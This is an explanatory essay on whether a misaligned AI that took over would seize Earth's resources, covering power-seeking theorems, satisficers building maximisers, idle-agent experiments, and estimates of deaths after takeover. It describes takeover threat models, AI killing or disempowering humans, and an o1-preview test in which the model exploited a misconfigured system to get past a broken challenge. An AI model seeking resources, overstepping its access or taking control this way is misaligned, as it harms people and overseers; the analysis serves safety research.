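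One rough estimate uses Epoch's index of AI capabilities. For AI progress to keep accelerating on ideas alone, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since companies introduced coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising. On this estimate, AI progress can't yet keep accelerating without more people or more hardware.

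Some accelerations would also reach a limit, for the same reason that extra processors give a limited speedup under Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the computation, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. In practice, AlphaEvolve made one important piece of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training overall by 1%.

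Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, add that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts steadier progress, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also increases waste and repetition.

Economists disagree about the wider economy for similar reasons. In the model that Jones and Tonetti fitted to US history, production and research are both gradually automated, but weak links limit the gain, so output in 2060 is only 19% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed list of tasks and a slow automation rate of about 2% a year, which a general-purpose AI might greatly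 exceed.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Together, these feedback loops can overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result is best read as a warning that growth could become very fast before some limit outside the model stopped it.

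The second loop turns output into more computers and laboratories. If Davidson and colleagues are right, ideas would become plentiful partly because the economy was using more matter and energy to find them.

### What a shortage of ideas would mean for humans

An AI short of ideas might value humans as a source of them. People have different bodies, histories and interests, which could lead them to ideas that an AI's copies would all miss. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) cites research in which people had more novel ideas after seeing varied examples. If the same were true of AIs, even mediocre human suggestions might be useful.

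Our numbers alone would not make us valuable to an AI for long. If AI were as energy-efficient as the human brain, the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about a million times as many minds as there are people. To stay valuable, we would have to contribute something those minds could not easily produce themselves.

Ideas are nonrival, which also weakens this protection. An AI with a copy of a human idea could use it everywhere without the person who thought of it. It would already have our books, papers and software, so only our future ideas would give it a reason to keep us around. A few million people might also be enough to provide most of the variety it wanted.

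An AI that valued our ideas would not have to leave us in charge. A company can value its researchers and still decide what they work on. An AI might keep people alive, comfortable and inventive while holding all the power, and that would still be a takeover. A better argument for leaving us free is that people may think more originally when nobody controls them, but this is a guess about what such an AI would find useful.

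The other response to a shortage of ideas is to search harder, by building more computers, running more experiments and trying more designs in parallel. Since each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, an AI might have to keep enlarging the search just to keep improving at the same rate. The shortage of ideas would then be a reason to want more matter, which undermines Argument C's inference from a shortage of ideas to a lack of interest in matter.

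How much matter an AI wanted would depend on what was limiting its search for new ideas. If it was waiting for a ten-year experiment to finish, another planet might be nearly useless to it. If it had a billion promising designs and nowhere to test them, it would have a strong reason to build more laboratories, probably on Earth in the early years.

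## Whether an AI would have a use for all that matter

An AI might know exactly how to turn asteroids into other things and still have no goal that gave it a reason to do so.

A shortage of goals would support Argument C better than a shortage of ideas does, because an AI that has achieved all its goals has no reason to expand its search for ways to achieve them. But an AI may not easily run out of goals. Even a satiable goal, meaning one that a limited amount of resources can fully achieve, can require more than Earth could supply.

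### Three goals in numbers

Suppose an AI controls a billionth of the Sun's output, about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could eventually capture the Sun's entire output. Let R be the fraction it controls, and V how well that fraction serves its goal.

- With a proportional goal, V = R. Twice the energy makes twice as many paperclips.
- With a logarithmic goal, V = log R. Every doubling adds the same amount, so going from one power station to two is worth as much as going from a million to two million.
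- With a capped goal, V rises in proportion to R until the AI controls a millionth of the Sun's output, and then stops rising.

The table shows how much of the total gain comes from each step up from a billionth of the Sun's output to all of it.

| Goal | The second billionth | Growing to a millionth | The last billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | one billionth | one millionth | one billionth |
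| Logarithmic | 3.3% | 33% | one 21-billionth |
| Capped | 0.1% | 100% | nothing |

Only an AI with a capped goal would have no use for the last billionth of the available resources. But even if that AI needed just a millionth of the Sun's output, it would need about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could therefore want only a tiny share of the Solar System's resources and still want everything on Earth while it was getting started.

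A tiny gain could also be worth pursuing. If acquiring the last billionth used up less than a billionth of the AI's resources, an AI with either a logarithmic or a proportional goal would acquire it, because it would end up with more than before.

The shape of the goal matters much more when the AI has to take a risk. Suppose an AI with a billionth of the Sun's output could gamble for all of it, and losing would leave it with a billionth of what it has now. The gamble would be worth taking if the chance of winning were better than one in a billion with a proportional goal, about one in a thousand with the capped goal, or one in two with the logarithmic goal. An AI with a logarithmic goal would always want more, but it would be far easier to deter than an AI with either of the other goals.

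### Tasks that are never quite finished

Some goals that look easy to satisfy might still lead an AI to use a lot of matter. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it might build more equipment to check.

The gains from checking shrink quickly. If the AI starts with a one-in-a-million doubt, and each tenfold increase in equipment cuts that doubt by a factor of ten, the tenth increase raises its chance of success by only about one part in 10¹⁵. But an AI that cares about nothing else has no better use for the equipment. It might also build defences around the finished paperclips, much as Bostrom's AI that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to protect that planet.

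Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky imagined an AI that has to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances. Proving one conjecture is a modest goal, but the AI doesn't know in advance how much computing the search will take, and if no proof exists, the search may never end. Turner adds that the AI may correctly predict that humans would disapprove, but it ranks plans only by their chance of producing a proof.

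In both examples the AI maximises a probability, which can nearly always rise a little further, and its goal includes no penalty for using matter. Even a small penalty for each tonne used would change its behaviour. The paperclip maker would stop checking once another tonne of equipment raised the probability by less than the penalty.

Turner tested a more general penalty, which he calls attainable utility preservation. The agent gets a reward for finishing its task and loses some of it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. The penalty made agents more cautious in small grid worlds and in larger ones based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die according to simple rules. No one knows whether it would restrain a much more capable AI in the real world.

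Turner also proved that in a range of simplified decision problems, most goals have an optimal plan that keeps the agent running and its options open. The basic reason is that a larger set of options is more likely to include the best outcome. If turning left leads to one outcome, turning right leads to a choice of three, and each of the four is equally likely to be the best for the agent's goal, then turning right is better for three-quarters of goals. He extended the results to many decision procedures that are not optimal.

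### When more options cannot hurt

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that Turner's theorems about optimal plans depend on symmetries in the environment and don't show that a trained AI would seek power. They give a much simpler result about resources. Let Π₁ be the set of plans an agent can carry out now, and Π₂ a larger set that includes all of them. If V*(Π) is the best value the agent can expect from any plan in a set, then

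V*(Π₂) ≥ V*(Π₁)

This holds because the agent can still choose any of its old plans, so its best option can't have become worse.

The result holds only if the agent's goal, its situation and the way the world works all stay the same. Every old plan must also still be available and worth as much as before, and gaining the new options must take nothing away from the agent. The baker can't lose by finding a free oven in her yard, because she can ignore it, but she could lose by buying one or by accepting a free one that blocks her door. The formula also allows the two sides to be equal. If she had already baked all the bread she wanted, for example, the free oven would add nothing.

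Asteroids do not meet these conditions. An AI would have to spend energy and years to reach them, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that acquiring resources can provoke responses that reduce their value. An AI whose goal was completely finished would gain nothing from asteroids, so any effort or risk would be a reason not to go. The paperclip maker would still have some doubt, but by then better checking might improve its chances by only one part in 10¹⁵. It should therefore stay at home if sending out probes had even a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting a war that destroyed the paperclips.

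So the result shows only that an AI would have no reason to refuse matter it could get without effort or harm. But the effort and the risk of harm might become very small if self-copying probes gathered the matter and the AI had no rivals left to provoke.

### Whether a modest AI would stay modest

In his Twitter thread answering the accelerationists, Yudkowsky gives two technical reasons to doubt that a modest AI would stay modest. One concerns satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing AI that needed a million paperclips could build a paperclip maximiser to make them. That plan would be good enough, and it might even take the least effort. The AI could also rewrite itself to become a maximiser.

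This shows that a satisficer could accept such a plan, but not that it would choose it, since ordering the paperclips from a shop would also be good enough. If the AI takes the first adequate plan it finds, or the one that needs the least effort, it would rarely start a small task by designing another AI. For a very large task, delegating to another AI might well be the easiest plan.

The risk would also add up over time. If each decision had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a maximiser that nobody could switch off, the chance of at least one after a thousand decisions would be about 63%. A satisficer would therefore need a positive reason not to build one, such as a goal that includes avoiding the damage a maximiser would do.

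Yudkowsky also argues that an AI would want the Sun's whole output if even one part of its goals had no limits. He expects training to give an AI messy goals with perhaps a hundred parts, and thinks it is simpler for a part to apply to the whole world than to come with neat limits on space, time and effort. Once the other 99 parts were satisfied, all remaining resources could go to the unlimited one, however little weight it had.

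The weight of the unbounded part would affect the decision again if expansion put the satisfied parts at risk. If the unbounded part had a millionth of the total weight, the AI should refuse any expansion with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of ruining everything else. The unbounded part would also give the AI a use for more matter only if matter helped with it. For example, an AI might care without limit about answering honestly, but having more matter wouldn't make its answers more honest.

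Many ordinary goals have a deadline. An AI that has to keep a greenhouse warm until Friday has no use for metal that would arrive from the asteroid belt in two years. Limiting a goal to one place offers weaker protection than a deadline, because distant matter can still serve a local goal.

Impatience has a similar effect to a deadline. Suppose an AI values each year's results half as much as the previous year's, and would need 31 years to capture all of the Sun's output, which is how long dismantling Mercury took in Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation. The wait would divide the value of that output by about two billion. The Sun emits 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so the AI would be roughly indifferent between having Earth's sunlight now and the Sun's whole output 31 years later. If it discounted the future by only 5% a year, the wait would divide the value by less than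 five, and the AI would still strongly prefer the Sun's whole output.

An AI would find the rest of the Solar System unattractive only if it were extremely impatient. That impatience would be bad for humans, because the AI would concentrate on Earth's resources instead of waiting for distant ones.

### Habits instead of goals

An AI might also not try to maximise anything. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that an AI trained with rewards will try to get as much reward as possible once it is in use. A child whose parents praised her for tidiness may grow up to tidy out of habit, without trying to earn as much praise as she can. Similarly, an AI trained to finish tasks might finish them and stop. They add that even an AI with a clear goal may gain nothing by continuing to run, since its task may be complete or another system may be about to take over.

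Yudkowsky expects training on hard problems to make AIs more tenacious. He cites a security test of o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, in which the model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start the program with an instruction to print the text.

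An AI this persistent could be very hard to stop if its task required a lot of matter. But people had given the model its task, and the test doesn't show that it had any goal beyond getting the text.

### What a curious AI would want

Schmidhuber, who expects AIs to spread across the galaxy, has also long promoted a goal that has little to do with mass. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines curiosity as the desire to find or create data with a regularity that the observer hasn't yet learned. Learning the regularity lets the observer compress the data, which means describing it more briefly. The reward is roughly

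L(before) − L(after)

where L is the number of bits the AI needs to describe what it has observed, before and after it improves its method.

For example, a million digits of π take up about 415,000 bytes. An AI that discovers the rule behind them can replace them with a short program and earn a large reward for the space saved. Another billion digits would earn it nothing, because it could already produce them. Random static would also earn it nothing, because there is no rule to learn.

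For such an AI, the millionth ordinary asteroid would be nearly worthless once it had learned what asteroids have in common. Earth, with its living things and eight billion people, would be much more interesting than most of the Solar System. This somewhat supports Schmidhuber's hope that AIs will protect life because it fascinates them. But the AI would not be rewarded for keeping what it studies safe, and it might learn a great deal from dangerous experiments on us.

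Curiosity could also create demand for matter indirectly, through the telescopes, laboratories and computers an AI would build to satisfy it. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, describes curious agents that store everything they observe because they treat the data as "holy". Compression would save some space, but an AI that never deleted data would need more memory, and so more matter, as long as it kept finding new things.

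### What current models do when nobody gives them a task

Researchers have recently begun to test what AI models do without a task, and many models do very little. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to the files of fictional public services, such as a city's budget proposals, with prompts like "Do what you want." In 80% of 1,800 runs, the model wrote no file and carried on until it reached the limit on turns or time, often rereading files it had already opened. Only 19% of runs produced a file or a task the model had set itself, compared with 86% when the prompt asked for a short summary. In almost a third of the open-ended runs, the model noted that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one.

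The models were mostly small or old, and their results differed widely. Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in any open-ended run, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, though much of it was boilerplate. When another prompt told the models to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the open problems in 87% of its runs, while nine other models averaged 3%. This suggests that language models are not inherently idle, and stronger ones may be idle less often.

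Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, found much more activity. He ran six leading models three times each and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. In seven runs the model started a project, in four it experimented on its own thinking, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. One o3 agent invented a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote the code, and found four bugs in it without being able to run it.

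No agent in Szeider's experiment asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is some evidence that those models lack a strong drive to acquire resources. But each run lasted only ten cycles, and the agents could only save notes and send messages to the person running the experiment. They had no money, computers or materials to collect.

Instructions can also keep an agent idle. According to *OpenLife* (2026), a project on self-directed agents, the default prompt in the popular framework OpenClaw told agents not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking", and to stay silent when idle. The project removed the prompt's anti-autonomy instructions. Tests that used the original prompt would partly measure how well agents obey it.

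The closest thing to a test of what an AI would do with matter is an experiment on a simulated island. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues gave each of 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 a virtual body and left it alone for 30 hours without a task. The island had twelve cubes, a ring and a rock. The agents stacked cubes into towers, climbed hills, drew patterns, tested the physics and sometimes did nothing.

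One of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough created new cubes, and noted that this meant "unlimited blocks". In the next hour it used 31 cubes to spell its name. By the second half of its stay, it had gone back to making patterns with the original twelve.

On the island, the demand for matter came mainly from the task. The same model used far more cubes when its goal required them. After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues asked the agents to build as many five-block towers as possible. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but eight of the 13 agents built more, and the best built 16, which takes 80 cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two.

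This is limited evidence, because the island reset every hour and a stockpile of cubes would have vanished. A file also described each agent as curious and easily bored, which encouraged it to play instead of accumulating things.

We can learn very little from these experiments about AIs that could reach the asteroids. Developers trained the models mainly to respond to people, and none of the models had a realistic chance to gain lasting resources. Yudkowsky similarly argues that we can't infer that unambitious people would turn down the universe, because nobody has offered it to them. Later systems may also have different training, longer memories and far greater abilities.

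### The AIs that expand

Even if most AIs were content with little, a few that kept expanding could end up with nearly everything. Suppose a million AIs started with equal resources, and one doubled its resources every year while the others stayed the same. After 20 years it would have about as much as all the others combined, and after 30 years, 99.9% of the total.

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, applies this reasoning to the whole universe. He accepts that most advanced civilisations may choose not to expand, but assumes that the few that do will control essentially all the resources. His model requires expansion to be rare, since we see no sign of it. The model assumes that some civilisations expand, so it can't count as evidence that expansion would happen.

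Schmidhuber expects selection to work the same way among AIs. *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023) quotes him as saying that AIs that do not go where the resources are "won't have an impact."

Selection could begin much earlier, in the companies that build AI. Yudkowsky imagines an OpenAI model that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would call this a failure and build another model. Developers have reason to prefer AIs that keep working, but they also have reason to want AIs that stop when the job is done, since few customers would want an assistant that acquired far more computing power than a task needed.

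Selection also requires several AIs with different goals, and nobody able to stop the ones that expand. If a single contented AI controlled the Solar System, there would be no competitors to select among. In the example with a million AIs, the contented ones start with almost a million times the expander's resources. They could easily stop it in the first few years if they noticed it and cared enough to act, but after 20 years the two sides would be evenly matched.

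Even AIs that wanted nothing more for themselves might spread across the Solar System to stop others from taking it. They would have to keep watch wherever a rival trying to expand could hide, including throughout the asteroid belt, and that would take probes, factories and energy.

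## Whether an indifferent AI would spare Earth

The abundance argument, Argument B, needs the premise that an AI with so much available elsewhere would have no reason to take the small share on which humans live. This is false for an indifferent AI that always has a use for more, because even a small share is useful to it. But abundance does mean that an AI would give up little by sparing us, and one that cared about us very slightly might do so.

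### Earth's share of the sunlight

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches Earth's distance d, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². A planet of radius r blocks a disc with an area of πr², so the share that it intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of about 6,370 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion.

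In his reply to the accelerationists, Yudkowsky applied this share to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH. One part in 2.2 billion of his $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he wouldn't do it unless he wanted what the money would pay for. Similarly, an AI that could capture all of the Sun's light would be slightly worse off if it let some fall on Earth, and an indifferent AI would get nothing it valued in return.

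One reader put Arnault's charitable donations at about $100 million, more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. Even if he gave all his money away at random, $77 at a time, he could make only 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than that. An AI might be more likely to care about humans than about most other things, though, because humans would have built it and its training data would be full of them.

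Yudkowsky also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted to keep us alive could do so even if the Solar System contained nothing but Earth and the Sun.

Leaving a gap for Earth in a Dyson swarm would give up more sunlight than the $77 suggests, because the Sun is much wider than Earth. For people on Earth to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 km across. That gap would let through 30,000 times as much light as Earth intercepts, which is about $2.3 million on Arnault's scale. The AI could recover nearly all of this light by putting more collectors near Earth to catch what misses the planet. It could also build the swarm outside Earth's orbit.

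### Taking both the Sun and the biosphere

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) responds to a common objection that an AI that doesn't care about us at all would mine asteroids because they hold far more resources than the biosphere. Soares answers that it could take both, and that it would have reason to take the biosphere if this yielded more energy than it used.

He recalls, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. His figure is about right for land. If the dry matter in all living things burned like wood, it would release about 2 × 10²² joules. The Sun gives out that much in about 50 millionths of a second, but humanity would take 35 years to use it. The biosphere would therefore be a negligible source of fuel for an AI with a Dyson swarm, but a valuable one for an AI that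 had just taken over our power stations.

An indifferent AI would leave alone anything that wasn't worth collecting, such as bacteria deep underground. But humans could die even if the AI never collected anything from them. Soares gives the example of an AI that encloses the Sun and lets the biosphere freeze. Without incoming heat, Earth's air would at first cool by about two degrees a day, and much of the land would freeze within a few weeks.

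Whether Earth would freeze depends on what the AI did with the energy. If the swarm orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does and radiated its waste heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now receives sunlight. The sky would go dark and crops would die, but the planet might stay warm. It would freeze if the AI beamed the energy elsewhere or pointed its radiators away from Earth. Either way, most people would starve unless somebody produced food for them without sunlight.

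Waste heat from industry on Earth could kill us much sooner, long before an AI needed all of the Sun's output. In both cases an AI that gave no weight to our deaths would have no reason to slow down to prevent them. (Soares adds that humans might build a rival AI, but that reason for killing us has nothing to do with resources.)

### Why trade might not protect us

Perhaps humans could trade with the AI for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this law of comparative advantage with two imaginary countries.

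| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each still gets what it wanted, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia gives up 2¼ buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1½, so both gain by trading at a price of two buns per hot dog.

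Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Sylvania's land could support machines that saved Freedonia two hours, and Freedonia could seize it with little loss, seizing the land would be better for Freedonia than trading. Ricardo's law compares trade with no trade, and assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep what they own. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived, but whose work often no longer covered the price of their hay.

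Feeding humans on crops also takes up land that an AI could use to generate power. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. In a sunny place, solar panels on that much land would produce around 100 kilowatts, enough to run 250 of the leading AI chips of 2020. A person would have to offer the AI something worth more than the work of those chips, or than any better use it had found for the power. The AI could feed people with much less energy if it made their food in factories, but it would still compare the value of their work with other uses of that energy.

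Trade could protect us as long as the AI would lose more than it gained by seizing our property, for instance because it still needed people to run factories. Soares expects this protection to end once an AI can rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

### How slight a preference would be enough

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend), accepts that a completely indifferent AI could kill us but doubts that an AI would be completely indifferent. In a comment on Soares's essay, he guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Let g be this gain as a fraction of everything the AI could ever have, and let w be the value it puts on our survival, on a scale where everything else it could achieve is worth 1. If nothing else gave it a reason to kill us, the AI would spare us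 when

w > g

An AI that gave our survival no weight (w = 0) would kill us for any gain, but one with w equal to a millionth would value our survival at least 1,000 times as much as the extra resources.

Christiano therefore thinks the debate should be about whether w is exactly zero, or very close to it. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay more than that to protect the environment or show respect to gods they don't believe in.

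This gives the abundance argument a more plausible third premise. Because the Solar System and the universe beyond it are so large, the AI would have only a weak reason to take Earth, and a slight preference for our survival could outweigh it. A slight preference for something else could be just as decisive. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and one that mildly dislikes humans.

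### What a short delay costs

The main drawback of sparing us would be lost time. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI might need this time to move people into shelters before its industry made the surface uninhabitable.

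A patient AI would lose very little by waiting. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a probe leaving today at nearly the speed of light could only ever reach places that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. A probe leaving a year later would fall short of that distance by about one light year. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the distance, so the year's delay would cost a fraction of about

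3 × 1 / 16.5 billion = 1 / 5.5 billion

This agrees well with the estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord in *The precipice* (2020) that the loss is about one part in five billion a year. The table uses his figure for an AI that weighs all times equally, and compares that AI with two less patient ones.

| Delay | Loss to a patient AI | Loss if it discounts by 5% a year | Loss if each year is worth half the last |
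|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | 0.4% | 6% |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | 5% | 50% |
| 100 years | 1 part in 50 million | 99% | nearly everything |

For a patient AI, the fraction lost to a month's delay is within Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part of the universe that we could still influence the affectable universe. It has about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars. By delaying a month, the AI would lose as much as 17 billion stars, and giving us the entire Solar System would add only one star to that loss.

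The delay would depend on how fast the AI's industry grew. Suppose the AI stopped expanding on Earth after eight doublings of energy use, which would warm the planet by just over two degrees, and made the next six doublings in space, where each took twice as long as on Earth. If industry on Earth doubled every year, this would add six years, and the AI would lose slightly more than a billionth of the affectable universe, which would be a tiny loss to a patient AI. If it doubled every ten days, the delay would be two months and the loss about one part in 30 billion. Greenblatt's estimate of less than a month therefore seems to depend on either very fast growth or shelters that let industry continue on Earth.

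A billionth of the affectable universe is about 20 galaxies, so the meaning of "slight" care matters. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. This AI would delay only about 21 minutes to save them, because it loses more than 6,000 stars with each second of delay.

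Greenblatt means a different kind of care, which would lead an AI to give up a small fraction of its resources however much it had. He argues in the discussion of his notes that humans often care in this way. Few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, even among those who say they want to maximise total good.

### When a slight preference would fail

An impatient AI might not spare us even if it cared about us a little. If it discounted the future by 5% a year, a month's delay would lose it 0.4% of everything it valued. It would have to care about us at least that much to spare us, which is over 200 million times what a patient AI would need. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover, since much of the benefit would come late, and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

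An AI could also lose a lot by delaying if it is racing other AIs. Suppose two AIs start with equal industries, and one pauses for a month to protect people. If their industries double every year, its share falls from 50% to about 49%. If they double every week, its share falls to less than 5%. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humans would die after a takeover. If all the AIs agreed to pause, none would fall behind, and each would lose only about one part in 60 billion. But AIs that could reach such an agreement could also divide everything among themselves without regard for humans.

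An AI that cared slightly about humans might also never act to save us. Human organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities, because somebody has to notice the opportunity, make a plan and supervise the work. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion could be better at this, but he doesn't rule out that it would know it cared slightly and still do nothing.

### Where a slight preference might come from

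Training might leave an AI with some concern for humans even if its developers failed to align it. Christiano expects the process that forms an AI's preferences to be messy, and sees many ways the AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. In another exchange with Soares, he argued that humans are the only advanced minds we have observed, and that we spend more than a millionth of our resources on weaker creatures. One example isn't much evidence, but it makes him doubt that such concern is extremely rare.

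Another reader of Soares's essay suggested that an AI might respect the boundaries of existing creatures. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid encroaching on the ones it found. The abundance argument predicts that an AI would leave us alone, which fits this kind of respect better than it fits affection.

Others might also reward the AI for sparing us. Greenblatt suggests that it could meet, or expect to meet, aliens who care about humans, and keep us alive to trade with them. Only a few of the aliens would have to care, as long as they offered the AI more resources than it would use to keep us alive.

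Christiano suggests that civilisations that survived the development of AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their creators, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might give up a trillionth of its resources to spare humans. Some philosophers also argue that acausal trade is possible, meaning that agents who can't communicate could cooperate because each expects others who reason the same way to do so too. Soares finds this kind of argument confused.

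These considerations would protect Earth only if the AI took them seriously, and some depend on beings we have never observed. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives a probability of no more than 10–15% that an AI would care even a little, with most of that from possible trade with aliens and only about 1% from concern left over from training.

Soares thinks making an AI care about us slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The care would have to survive as the AI became much more capable and thought about what it really wanted. The AI would also have to care about the people who exist now, rather than about something we resemble. An AI that liked having human-like things around might get more of what it liked by taking us apart and building puppets from the pieces.

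Soares expects that people who decided to preserve the environment might also redesign it, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way could end up keeping an improved copy that we wouldn't recognise as ourselves.

In the other exchange, Christiano replied that ordinary kindness involves paying attention to what others say they want. He argued that if a weaker species told us our help was as bad as murder, most people would try something else. Soares was partly persuaded, and said he would take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans alive but change them in ways it preferred.

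In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares describes a more hopeful possibility, though he doubts it. People are good at detecting when others only pretend to care, so genuine care is useful in human society. If developers could instil something similar in AI fairly easily, the AI might be willing to cooperate with us even if its tastes in art and humour were very different from ours.

Soares's difficulty is much smaller if the AI only has to avoid killing people who object than if it has to work out and promote what is best for us, because avoiding killing them requires no detailed theory of human values. Christiano's argument therefore seems stronger as a case that humans would survive than that they would live well. Neither argument establishes how likely an AI is to spare people in this limited way, and the evidence from one species and current AI models is too limited to settle the question.

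### How many people would die

Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He expects about 50% of people alive at the time to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25%. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years. The estimates come from informal notes that he describes as fairly low-effort.

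He begins with the deaths that industrial expansion could cause:

1. The chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, from its own preferences or from trade, is about 85%.
2. A slight motive fails about 20% of the time, because of impatience, races or neglect. That leaves a chance of roughly 70% that such a motive exists and is enough.
3. The AI has a large motive in perhaps 30% of cases, which would overcome most of these problems. This lowers the failure rate to about 15% and raises the chance of success to 72%.
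4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more.

The result is about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die, including extinction |
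| An AI that wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

If we treat the three causes as independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%, so extinction is about 22% likely. He rounds this up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points. The expected share of people killed is then about 51%, close to his headline figure.

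The estimate depends very heavily on the first number in the list, the chance of even a slight motive. If that chance were 12.5% instead of 85%, in line with the more pessimistic comment, the chance that the motive existed and was enough would fall from 72% to 11%. Industrial expansion would then kill most people in nearly all takeovers. The estimate therefore mainly shows what follows if Greenblatt is right about slight kindness and trade. Christiano also guesses that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

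Levin, who answered Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong in 2026, expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone or leave only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%. We can't compare the 29% directly with Greenblatt's 25%, because Levin's three probabilities also cover futures without a takeover.

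The largest difference is over the middle cases. Levin doubts that billions of people would passively die while an AI expanded around them. If the oceans were about to boil, humans would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also expects human defences to fail all at once. Hospitals, armies and power grids would keep deaths low until they broke down, and then deaths would rise steeply.

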